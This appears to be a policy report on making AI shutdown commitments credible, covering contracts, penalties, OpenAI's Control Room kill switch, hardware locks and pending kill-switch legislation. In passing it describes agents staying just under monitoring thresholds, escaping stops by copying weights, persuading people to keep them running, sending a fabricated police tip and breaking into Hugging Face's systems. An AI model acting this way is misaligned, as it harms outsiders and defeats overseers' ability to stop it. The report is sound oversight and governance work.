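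Its first use came in October 2019, after a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby while streaming the attack on Twitch, Amazon's video service. Twitch said that about five people watched live and about 2,200 saw the recording before it took the video down, roughly half an hour after the stream ended. Copies spread on Telegram, which was not a member. In May 2022 Twitch cut off the stream of a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site got more than three million views. Twitch's fast response achieved little once somebody had saved the video, which is a clear case of the weakest-link problem.

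### A worm that changed its habits

The Conficker Working Group formed only after the Conficker worm had appeared, so it was a standing agreement in the narrower sense that its members arranged to block each day's threat before it arrived. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and from November 2008 Conficker infected millions of Windows machines. Every day the infected machines generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. Whoever controlled the worm had to register only one of those addresses to take command of the infected machines.

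Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of addresses, so they could calculate them in advance. Microsoft, several security firms, the body that coordinates internet names (ICANN) and some of the registries that run endings such as .com then set out to register or block the addresses first. They announced their group in February 2009. The trigger was exact because an address was either on the list or not, but members were volunteers and faced no penalty for failing to block one.

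Within weeks, a new version of the worm appeared that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 100 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had to persuade registries around the world to join, and it largely succeeded. But the new version could also pass orders directly between infected machines, and in April its controllers used that route to distribute an update. The group had restricted only the worm's use of addresses to receive orders, and millions of infected computers kept running.

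The effort also showed that existing contracts can hinder people who want to help. ICANN later created a fast procedure that lets registries request relief from their contracts while they deal with a security threat. Hosts would need similar relief from their uptime guarantees.

### The five cases side by side

| Arrangement | Parties | Speed | Clarity of the trigger | Penalty for a breach | Does the thing being stopped adapt? |
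|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | 15 exchanges and FINRA (2012) | Seconds, or about a minute for futures | Very clear: a published percentage | Legal sanctions | Traders may sell before a halt |
| Protocol on failing banks | 18 banks at first, 400 legal entities by 2024 | Immediate once the authorities act | Clear, but officials may choose not to act | An early exit has no legal force | Partners may withdraw money before the delay starts |
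| Content Incident Protocol | Four founding companies, later more than 30 | Minutes to hours | Fairly clear, with some judgement | Almost none | People edit and repost the video |
| Conficker Working Group | Security firms and over 100 registries | Blocks in place before each day's list | Exact | None | Yes: its authors rewrote it within weeks |
| Railway | Train crews, signallers and controllers | Many minutes on foot, almost instant with a wire | Clear: a train stopped on the line | Mainly discipline at work | No |

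### Why people could rely on these promises

The most believable promises left the promiser little to decide. An exchange stops trading when it receives a message, without weighing the chance of a crash against the fees it would lose. A host that judges the danger for itself has a financial reason to underestimate it, and a trigger based on a published number removes the opportunity to do so.

Everyone can also see when an exchange breaches its agreement. If one exchange kept trading for ten minutes after the others had halted, thousands of brokers would know, so detection would be almost certain and even a moderate penalty would deter a breach. The banks' protocol hardly depends on detection. A platform's failure to share a hash is much harder to notice, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the platform was slow, careless or unwilling.

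The exchanges' promise is also easier to keep because they give up little in each halt. Trading stops for only fifteen minutes, every exchange is affected equally, and customers can't avoid the halt by moving to a competitor. The Conficker volunteers gave up more, in staff time and unpaid work, and kept their promise without any threat of punishment. They were specialists who knew one another and shared a dislike of the worm, and nobody asked them to cut off a valuable customer. Their success is encouraging for sharing warnings and blocking an agent's connections, but it is little evidence of whether a host would accept $20 million of losses.

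Voluntary membership proved too narrow in different ways. The banks' protocol at first missed many of the customers who might rush to pull out, so regulators extended it to them through the banks they needed. The forum on terrorist content has had no similar way to put pressure on Telegram. The developer of a closed model can apply such pressure by refusing to supply any host that won't join. For open weights, the nearest equivalent might be a government rule for companies that rent out large numbers of specialised chips. Recruiting more registries would not have stopped Conficker, because the worm could also receive orders from other infected computers.

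### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The exchanges all accept the same index, which an independent company calculates. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group still wanted a separate organisation to run a second calculation as a safeguard. AI has no comparable measure, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Perez observes that the company under suspicion largely judges the evidence itself, and that an AI system can corrupt that evidence. A count of unauthorised logins from independent records would be closer to an index, but it would cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

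The exchanges and banks also know where to find what they are stopping. They can list the shares and contracts, and only a limited number of organisations can trade those shares or end those contracts. A model with open weights is more like the Christchurch video. It is worse in one respect because, unlike a copied video, a copied agent can keep working and perhaps make more copies. The resemblance is weaker for the largest models. If a few dozen hosts own most of the hardware that can run them at scale, an agreement among those hosts could be more like a trading halt.

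The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may react to the planned response. People already react to the prospect of trading halts. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence from China that selling intensified as prices neared the threshold, because traders wanted to get out before the market closed. The working group found no sign of this in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the index fell by 6.07 per cent and then rose again without reaching the 7 per cent threshold. But the group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which the market did not approach. An AI agent that knew the hosts would act at 50 failed logins a minute could stay at 49. The parties may therefore need to keep some exact thresholds secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check that everyone respected them.

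An adversary can also attack the stop control itself. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. People took weeks to rewrite Conficker, but a capable agent might change its methods while the hosts were still on the telephone. The group responding to Conficker could also calculate which addresses the worm would use the next day, because it followed a fixed procedure. Nobody can calculate where an agent will go next, so the hosts would have to agree in advance to block whatever account or address the investigators identified, rather than a list they had already seen.

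## Contracts, penalties, tests and technical locks

A host that promises to block any account or address the investigators identify gives them a lot of power over its business, so it would want the limits of that power in writing. AI companies already have some written arrangements, but these mostly concern sharing information and controlling their own systems.

### What companies have agreed so far

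In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in advanced models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so three of the largest cloud businesses are represented. Members may use the information for nine purposes, such as improving detection and preparing incident plans, none of which clearly covers cutting off a particular customer. The Forum describes no duty to stop a system, and expects the affected developer to lead the response to an incident.

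The US government's advice is also voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity respectively, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to shut down unwanted activity, check containment before agents resume, and coordinate with affected parties. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the agencies recommend drills, outside auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems.

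An executive at the security firm Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guide neglects the organisations that agents harm. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October, and about half affected an outsider. The guide's definition of a control incident also excludes an agent that somebody has tricked with malicious instructions. This exclusion may help researchers who study why agents misbehave, but a stop agreement should cover both cases, because a haulier whose prices an agent is changing needs it stopped whether or not somebody tricked it.

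Six companies made further voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September, including outside assessments and a board committee. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other developers' models, did not sign.

Individual contracts may go further, but companies seldom publish them. A host's terms may also let it suspend a customer who endangers others. That is of limited use to the hauliers, because the host can choose not to suspend the agent.

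### A clause for the freight company's host

The freight company, the developer and the host could put terms like these in their contracts:

- The host names a contact and a deputy, one of whom answers within 10 minutes at any hour.
- A notice is confirmed if it comes through an authenticated channel, identifies the system to stop, and includes a record from a computer that neither the accuser nor the agent controls.
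- If narrower restrictions have failed, the host stops the server within 15 minutes of a confirmed notice.
- Customers can't claim refunds or damages for a stop that the host made in good faith.
- A fund to which all the parties contribute pays part of the losses from a needless stop.
- Resellers put the same terms in their contracts with their own customers.

The hauliers still have to find out whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents IDs that can link them to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The person or company need not be publicly identified. A misbehaving agent might hide its ID, but the hauliers could refuse to deal with agents that don't show one. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

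The deadlines change the host's incentives by making a refusal easier to detect. A host that does nothing can say it is still investigating if it has no deadline, but missing a deadline puts its failure to act on record. In the condition for a single party, the host compares its own cost of stopping with its share of the harm avoided plus the expected penalty for refusing, which rises with the chance of detection. If the deadlines raised that chance from 50 to 95 per cent, the penalty needed in the invented case, at a 30 per cent chance of danger, would fall from $28 million to about $15 million.

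The duty to act on a confirmed notice also stops the host from deciding for itself how likely the danger is. The host may still dispute whether a notice was confirmed, but an arbitrator can settle that from the records.

Protection from customers' claims lowers the host's cost of stopping a system. If refunds and claims make up $12 million of the hypothetical $20 million that a stop costs the host, protection reduces its cost to $8 million. The total cost does not fall, because the customers now bear the $12 million, and they may want lower prices or insurance in return. The protection should not cover a host that carelessly stops the wrong server. The contract also cannot bind third parties who never signed it, such as a shop waiting for a delivery.

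Compensation for needless stops can reduce the host's average cost further, but the money should come from a shared fund, because having to pay it would raise the host's cost. The host's contribution to the fund doesn't affect its decision, because it contributes the same amount whether or not it stops the agent. The table shows how the terms affect a host that would bear 1 per cent of the hypothetical $2 billion of harm. The last column assumes a 50 per cent chance of detection.

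| Terms in force | Chance of danger at which the host stops without a penalty | Penalty needed to make it stop at 2.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | $39 million |
| Customers can't claim | 40% | $15 million |
| Customers can't claim, and the fund pays half the host's losses from a needless stop | 25% | About $7 million |
| Customers can't claim, and the fund pays all those losses | Any | None |

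Full compensation for needless stops goes too far, because the host would then stop the agent on the slightest suspicion. It would bear the $8 million cost of stopping only when the danger was real, and in that case stopping would save it $20 million. Partial compensation gives the host some reason to question a weak notice. Somebody also has to decide afterwards whether the stop was needless, which is difficult if the host acted before the agent did any damage.

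An accuser should be liable only for knowingly sending a false notice, because a haulier that might owe $50 million for an honest mistake would probably keep quiet.

Without the term on resellers, a reseller could rent out part of the host's computers on ordinary terms, and its customers could still bring claims over a shutdown. The agent could also move to a reseller that has no duty to shut it down.

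### Penalties and deposits

Companies can already write penalties into contracts, but American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. In the hypothetical case, a refusal to shut down would cause an average of $600 million in harm, far more than the $28 million penalty, but a court might ask how much of that harm would fall on the companies that signed.

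A host could evade the penalty by signing through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, or by disputing every notice until the others give up. The penalty can also fall unfairly on a host, such as one that answered late because of a flood. A small charge for a late answer and a large one for a refusal would reduce that unfairness.

Patell and Guest (2026) examine in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some of the measures they consider would make breaking the promise later more harmful to the United States. They warn that the gains from breaking it could grow until that harm seems small, and that the people in charge or their aims could change. Both problems apply to hosts. A penalty that deters a host this year may not deter it once its AI business is ten times larger, and a new owner may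 care less about the agreement. The parties could set the penalty as a share of revenue and require any buyer of the host to take over its obligations.

A deposit is more reliable than a penalty if the host might be unable or unwilling to pay. The host gives $28 million to a bank, which returns it when the agreement ends unless an arbitrator finds a breach. Businesses routinely use deposits like this when they buy and sell companies, so the parties could set one up quickly. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, tying up the money would cost $1.4 million a year, less whatever the deposit earned. A mistaken forfeit does relatively little harm, since an appeal can return the money. But a deposit doesn't make a breach easier to detect.

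The parties also have to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If the accuser does, a competitor could profit by inventing a breach. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes a "burnable" bond in its theoretical scheme for governing agents, so the deployer can lose the money without anyone else gaining it. The scheme also limits the deployer's liability while the deployer operates within authorised limits. The host's clause similarly offers protection from claims in exchange for acting on notices.

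### Letting somebody else decide

The host could instead authorize an independent body to order a stop. The body might have only a contractual right to give the order, or it might hold credentials that let it stop the server without the host's help. If it holds credentials, the host's desire to keep its revenue matters little, so long as the host can't lock the body out.

The legal side should be fairly easy, because companies already give outside security firms access to their systems. Staffing the body day and night with people who can judge the evidence would be harder. A reluctant host could withhold information or lobby to have the body's budget cut. The body might also be too ready to act, since it loses no customers when it stops the wrong system. Anyone who stole its credentials could shut down servers at every host in the agreement. Limiting the credentials to named systems and requiring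 two people to use them would reduce that danger.

Chandra and colleagues propose letting the people affected by an agent decide whether it keeps running. These people contribute units of a special currency for or against it, and each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector who contributes 36 units counts for only 36, despite spending more than the supporters combined. Approval lasts for a fixed period and releases a limited amount of computing power. Starting an agent takes at least as large a margin as keeping it running, which can prevent small shifts of opinion from switching it on and off.

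This voting scheme might suit a town that wants to review its traffic-control agent every month. It is a poor fit for an emergency, because voting takes time and the scheme does not cover catastrophic or irreversible harm. It also needs a way to stop people from voting under several identities. The agent might also persuade people to keep it running, which the paper calls its central open problem.

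### Automatic suspension

OpenAI announced an automatic shutdown system of its own on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an ID from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks that the ID is still valid. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room cancels the ID, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that the system covers all research jobs that run a model. Public services have separate shutdown systems.

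Hosts could learn from this design because the switch is outside the job it controls, so the job can't keep using the model by ignoring an instruction to shut down. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other software may keep running. If the freight company's agent had left an ordinary program on a haulier's computer, that program could go on changing prices without the model. An agent could also avoid the check by running a copy of the model on a machine outside the system. According to the National Law Review, the agencies' guide singles out copied weights and models running unmonitored as concerns.

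When Control Room makes a mistake, researchers lose time. If a host used the same rule for all its customers, a fault in one central service could cut off hospitals and haulage firms. The host would need backup copies of the service, and customers who can't tolerate an interruption would need a substitute ready.

Control Room helps OpenAI stop its models, but OpenAI built it and can change it. It would become a commitment device if OpenAI needed another company's agreement to restart a cancelled job. Products for deployers have the same limitation. The Indian Express reports in *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* that since 3 November the security firm CrowdStrike has sold a switch that ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. The freight company could buy this switch today, but the hauliers would still have to trust the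 company to use it.

### Chips that enforce the agreement

Hardware could constrain the owner more tightly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could stop the chip from working unless the owner followed certain rules, such as holding a current licence for large computations. Either the owner alone or a group of governments could have the power to change the rules.

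A technical lock is only a convenience if the host can rewrite its rules by itself. It becomes a commitment if, for example, any change during the next year needs the consent of the developer and an independent body, because the host then can't simply change its mind when a large customer complains.

The parties, not the processor, would judge whether the model had misbehaved, and would decline to renew the licence if it had. A chip can't easily distinguish a model booking a lorry from one breaking into a haulier's computer.

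The length of the licence limits how long an agent can keep running after the parties decide to stop it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working, though the interval could be shorter. If licences also lasted three months and the parties decided to stop an agent at a random moment, they would wait six weeks on average for the current licence to expire. With hourly licences, the average wait would be half an hour, but a failure at the organisation that issues them would shut down every chip within an hour. For emergencies, the parties would probably do better to combine a fairly long licence with a separate stop signal, and rely on the expiry only if the host blocked the signal.

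A developer could also encrypt its model so that it runs only on particular chips. The developer could then supply the model only to hosts that had accepted the clause, and their resellers could not move it elsewhere. In the earlier case of the agent on leased machines, this would give the developer some of the control that its licence did not provide.

Nobody can rely on such a system yet. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security or on how complicated the rules could be, but they were confident that some version was technically feasible. Owners could avoid the lock by using older chips or models small enough to escape the rules, and a government might be able to open the enclosure. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the chip's secret keys. It could also disable the chip permanently, but then a false detection might destroy expensive equipment. The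 designers would keep this mechanism separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

### Checking that the stop works

Checking whether a host kept its promise to shut down an AI system should take far fewer resources than closely monitoring the system, because the main evidence is when the notice arrived and when the server stopped. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also reports that tighter security for its research environments has caused "great cost and delays".

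The host has to keep that evidence long enough for a breach to be discovered and confirmed. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm another, TechRadar reports. A host that deleted its logs after 30 days would have nothing left to check in cases like these. Keeping them for a year, with a copy held by a third party, would be safer. The Mitiga executive also recommends using logs from the system that receives an agent's actions and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked.

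Outside auditors can compare these logs with the notices from the hauliers and the developer. An auditor who examined a random half of all notices, and never missed a breach, would provide the 50 per cent chance of detection in the invented case. But an auditor whom the host chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, so the other parties should choose the auditor. What auditors should check also needs more work. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh among the most important security priorities.

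An unannounced drill can show whether somebody answers at three in the morning, whether that person has the right password, and how long the server takes to stop. But a drill on a dummy agent is little evidence of whether the host would be willing to stop a live system. The parties could make the test more realistic by paying a few customers to let the host stop their live systems and move them to substitutes. This would also show how much a stop costs.

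Drills are a slow way to prove high reliability. A host that fails 14 per cent of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of passing 20 drills in a row, so such a run is weak evidence that a host is more reliable than that. When an agent can move among 20 hosts, each needs to be about 99.7 per cent reliable. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,000 drills without a failure, or one a day for nearly three years. A host can test an automatic control that often, but not its night staff, which is another reason to rely on automatic controls for the narrow restriction.

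Real stops are better evidence than drills because customers actually lose service. The parties should record when the harm began, when somebody detected it, when the notice arrived, when somebody decided to act and when the agent stopped. OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only the time after the decision. CIOL reported that OpenAI had published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it had used the system or how many of the resulting stops were false alarms. A host should publish these figures by size of customer, since a host that promptly stops the agents of a hundred small customers may still hesitate to stop those of its largest.

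### Rigid promises and extortion

Parties that bind themselves more firmly are less able to respond to situations they didn't foresee. A rule written for lorry bookings might stop an agent that has since started scheduling ambulances. Binding promises also create opportunities for extortion. Someone able to forge a confirmed notice could threaten the freight company with the invented $50 million loss, and a company whose signature is needed to renew a licence could refuse to sign until it is paid.

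But discretion also exposes people to pressure. If an engineer can restart the server alone, an angry customer can demand it, and a criminal or a capable AI agent can offer a bribe or make threats. There is much less reason to target an engineer who lacks that power. In 1960, Schelling made the same argument about negotiations.

If the parties require several people to approve an exception, they can keep most of this advantage and still allow for mistakes. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and any three can lift a stop. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within an hour, at least three will be reachable about 99 per cent of the time. If all five had to agree, the figure would be only 59 per cent. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any particular key, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.1 per cent. No single keyholder can demand money for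 its consent, because the others can do without it. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If all five use the same faulty software to protect their keys, a thief may get them all at once.

The narrow restriction should stay in force during an appeal. If the host couldn't restrict anything until the appeal was decided, customers would appeal just to keep their agents running. The freight company could ask the keyholders to review a complete stop within a few hours, and the keyholders could approve a limited exception for the ambulances without restoring the agent's access to the hauliers.

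Expiry dates limit the damage from a badly written rule, but the host or the agent then knows how long it has to wait for the rule to lapse. The parties could review the rules every year and let a rule lapse only if no incident is under way. A stop already in force should continue past the expiry date until the outside reviewer approves a restart.

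## What governments can order, at home and across borders

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the freight company's agent moves to a host that never signed, the other parties can ask that host for help but can't require it. A government can compel the host to stop the agent if an official has the legal power to order it and the country can enforce the order against the host.

Governments can order a company to stop a particular system, require companies to be able to stop their systems, or promise other countries to act against systems on their own territory. Politicians tend to call all three a "kill switch", but requiring companies to install a switch doesn't settle who must use it.

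Perez illustrates that gap with an escalator accident. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Other passengers went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The law required the button and its markings, and anyone was allowed to press it, but it was no passenger's job to do so.

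### Forty instruments and seven binding rules

Perez also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The count of seven matters less than what the 40 instruments omit. One binding law in a large market can do more than thirty sets of guidelines, so the count doesn't show how well people are protected. But if all 40 instruments omit part of what several companies would need to know during an incident, a host can't rely on the law alone for a complete procedure.

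The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that the Act rarely gives enough detail to settle who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

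Perez finds that US state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but don't give officials the power to interrupt a running system. He proposes a duty to maintain a working stop mechanism at every site where someone could halt an agent, and an emergency power to order infrastructure companies to stop agents. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. He also wants safeguards for when the stop mechanism fails. Unlike most existing proposals, his plan would cover the data-centre operator in the case of the agent on leased machines.

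### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require that AI systems can be shut down and would let the government order a shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update them every year.

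A company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow the model, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version before shutting it down. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

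The department could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
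- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last trigger is very broad. The freight company's agent would probably meet it at the first unauthorised login, long before the damage reached $100 million. But a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users arguably pursues an unintended goal too. The main protection against absurd orders is that any action must be proportionate to the incident.

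In another respect the power is narrow, because the department can use it only after determining that an incident has occurred. A credible risk is enough for a company to use its own graduated measures, but not for an emergency order. So the bill would have been a doubtful basis for the order against Fable 5, because that order rested on fear of what people might do with a jailbreak. The fourth trigger may not apply either when a model does exactly what a criminal intends, unless it is enough that the developer didn't share the criminal's goal.

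Before issuing an order, the secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had acted. The department would then check that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

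The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill has no rule for ending an order. A company that had fixed the fault would have to persuade the department or the court, and neither would have a standard to apply. The outside reviewer in the freight company's procedure, who doesn't lose money while the system is off, could help by giving the department a report on the repair.

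### Would the fines be high enough?

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The department would be checking compliance with its own order, so the chance of detection would be close to 100 per cent. In the invented freight case, it would then take a $19.5 million penalty to make a host that bears 1 per cent of the harm stop the agent at a 2.5 per cent chance of danger. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order for one day would be slightly more than that.

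For the smallest companies covered, which earn $500 million a year from the technology, the maximum fine of $20 million a day is nearly 15 times a day's revenue. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could keep more revenue by refusing the order than it would lose in fines. Refusing would still be risky, because the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignore a court can face much worse than a fine.

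The fine for a violation comes after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so it gives a developer a reason to obey but can't stop the system if the developer refuses. The department would then need the host to shut the system down, and the bill may not cover the host.

### Hosts, downloads and test runs

The bill applies to a system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

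A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model might well meet all these conditions. A company that only rents out machines on which a customer runs its own copy probably wouldn't, because it doesn't operate the model or offer it to anyone. In the invented case of the agent on leased machines, the data-centre operator who could have stopped the agent would almost certainly be exempt, and so would the freight company, which uses a model but doesn't supply one.

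Distributors that only offer files to download are probably exempt for the same reason. A developer with open weights and a large hosted service could be covered, but it could shut down only the copies on its own service. When the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how developers release their weights, so it might try to extend the coverage. A court would probably have to decide how far it could go.

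Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. A model released in June earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so its developer would not be covered for that model when it was newest and least understood. The department could avoid this by treating all of a developer's models as one technology, but it would be safer for Congress to change the wording.

The bill may also fail to cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into Hugging Face's systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. It also deals with systems that companies make available to others, whereas the agents used a model that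 OpenAI had not released.

A lawyer could answer the first objection by pointing out that the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as something that happens in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the phrase covered the whole exercise. Congress could settle this by stating that the exception ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

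Even a perfectly drafted power would not have helped Hugging Face between 13 and 20 July, because nobody knew whom to order. The bill requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day, so that deadline would have made no difference. Fifteen days is far too long for a victim still under attack, who would be better served by the ten-minute reply in the freight company's procedure.

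### Bills that leave the decision to others

A simpler bill from Republican senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Leaving that decision to the company would reduce the danger of government misuse, but it would do little about a developer that has a working switch and a financial reason not to use it.

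Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. He warned that an open-ended rule might cover search engines and software that helps doctors with prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. Paul's concern about breadth was reasonable, but a threshold based on computing power and revenue, like the one in Lieu's bill, would exclude most ordinary software.

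The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations whose networks the agents enter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time, according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to adopt these safeguards, while other organisations could choose to. A haulier that followed the standards might notice the freight company's agent sooner and would know whom to call. The bill's supporters include the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could sell more of their products if it passed.

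| Bill | Main requirement | Who decides to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large suppliers of the most expensive models must be able to restrict and stop them | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Advanced models sold in the United States must have a kill switch | The company |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agencies and federal contractors must be able to find agents and revoke their access | The organisation whose network the agent is using |

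None of the three was law at the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Kennedy's bill had not advanced since the September objection. On 24 September, Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

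Lieu's bill may have a better chance in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and he will join the House leadership in January. It also has some Republican support. PolicyRisk lists Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida as cosponsors. But even if the new majority wants to legislate on AI, it may not choose this bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources thought only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats were still divided over whether a new committee should handle AI.

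A separate proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would bar companies from training or modifying covered systems and from releasing new ones. The pause wouldn't by itself stop an agent that customers were already using.

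While these bills were pending, the administration chose a voluntary agreement. In the White House accord of September, six companies made promises about their internal controls. President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It isn't legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk displeasing the president but wouldn't face a fine set by law. The accord may make the companies better at controlling their own systems, but it doesn't give any official the power to order a stop, and a haulier can't enforce it.

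### California, Europe, Britain and China

California may act before Congress if it follows its panel's advice to let state officials order emergency shutdowns. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

A state order could have national effects, because many developers are based in California and models are seldom offered in only one state. But federal law might block it. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws. Shutdown orders aren't on the original list of barred subjects, but a developer would probably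 argue that they amount to a barred obligation.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers that come close to a stop order. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

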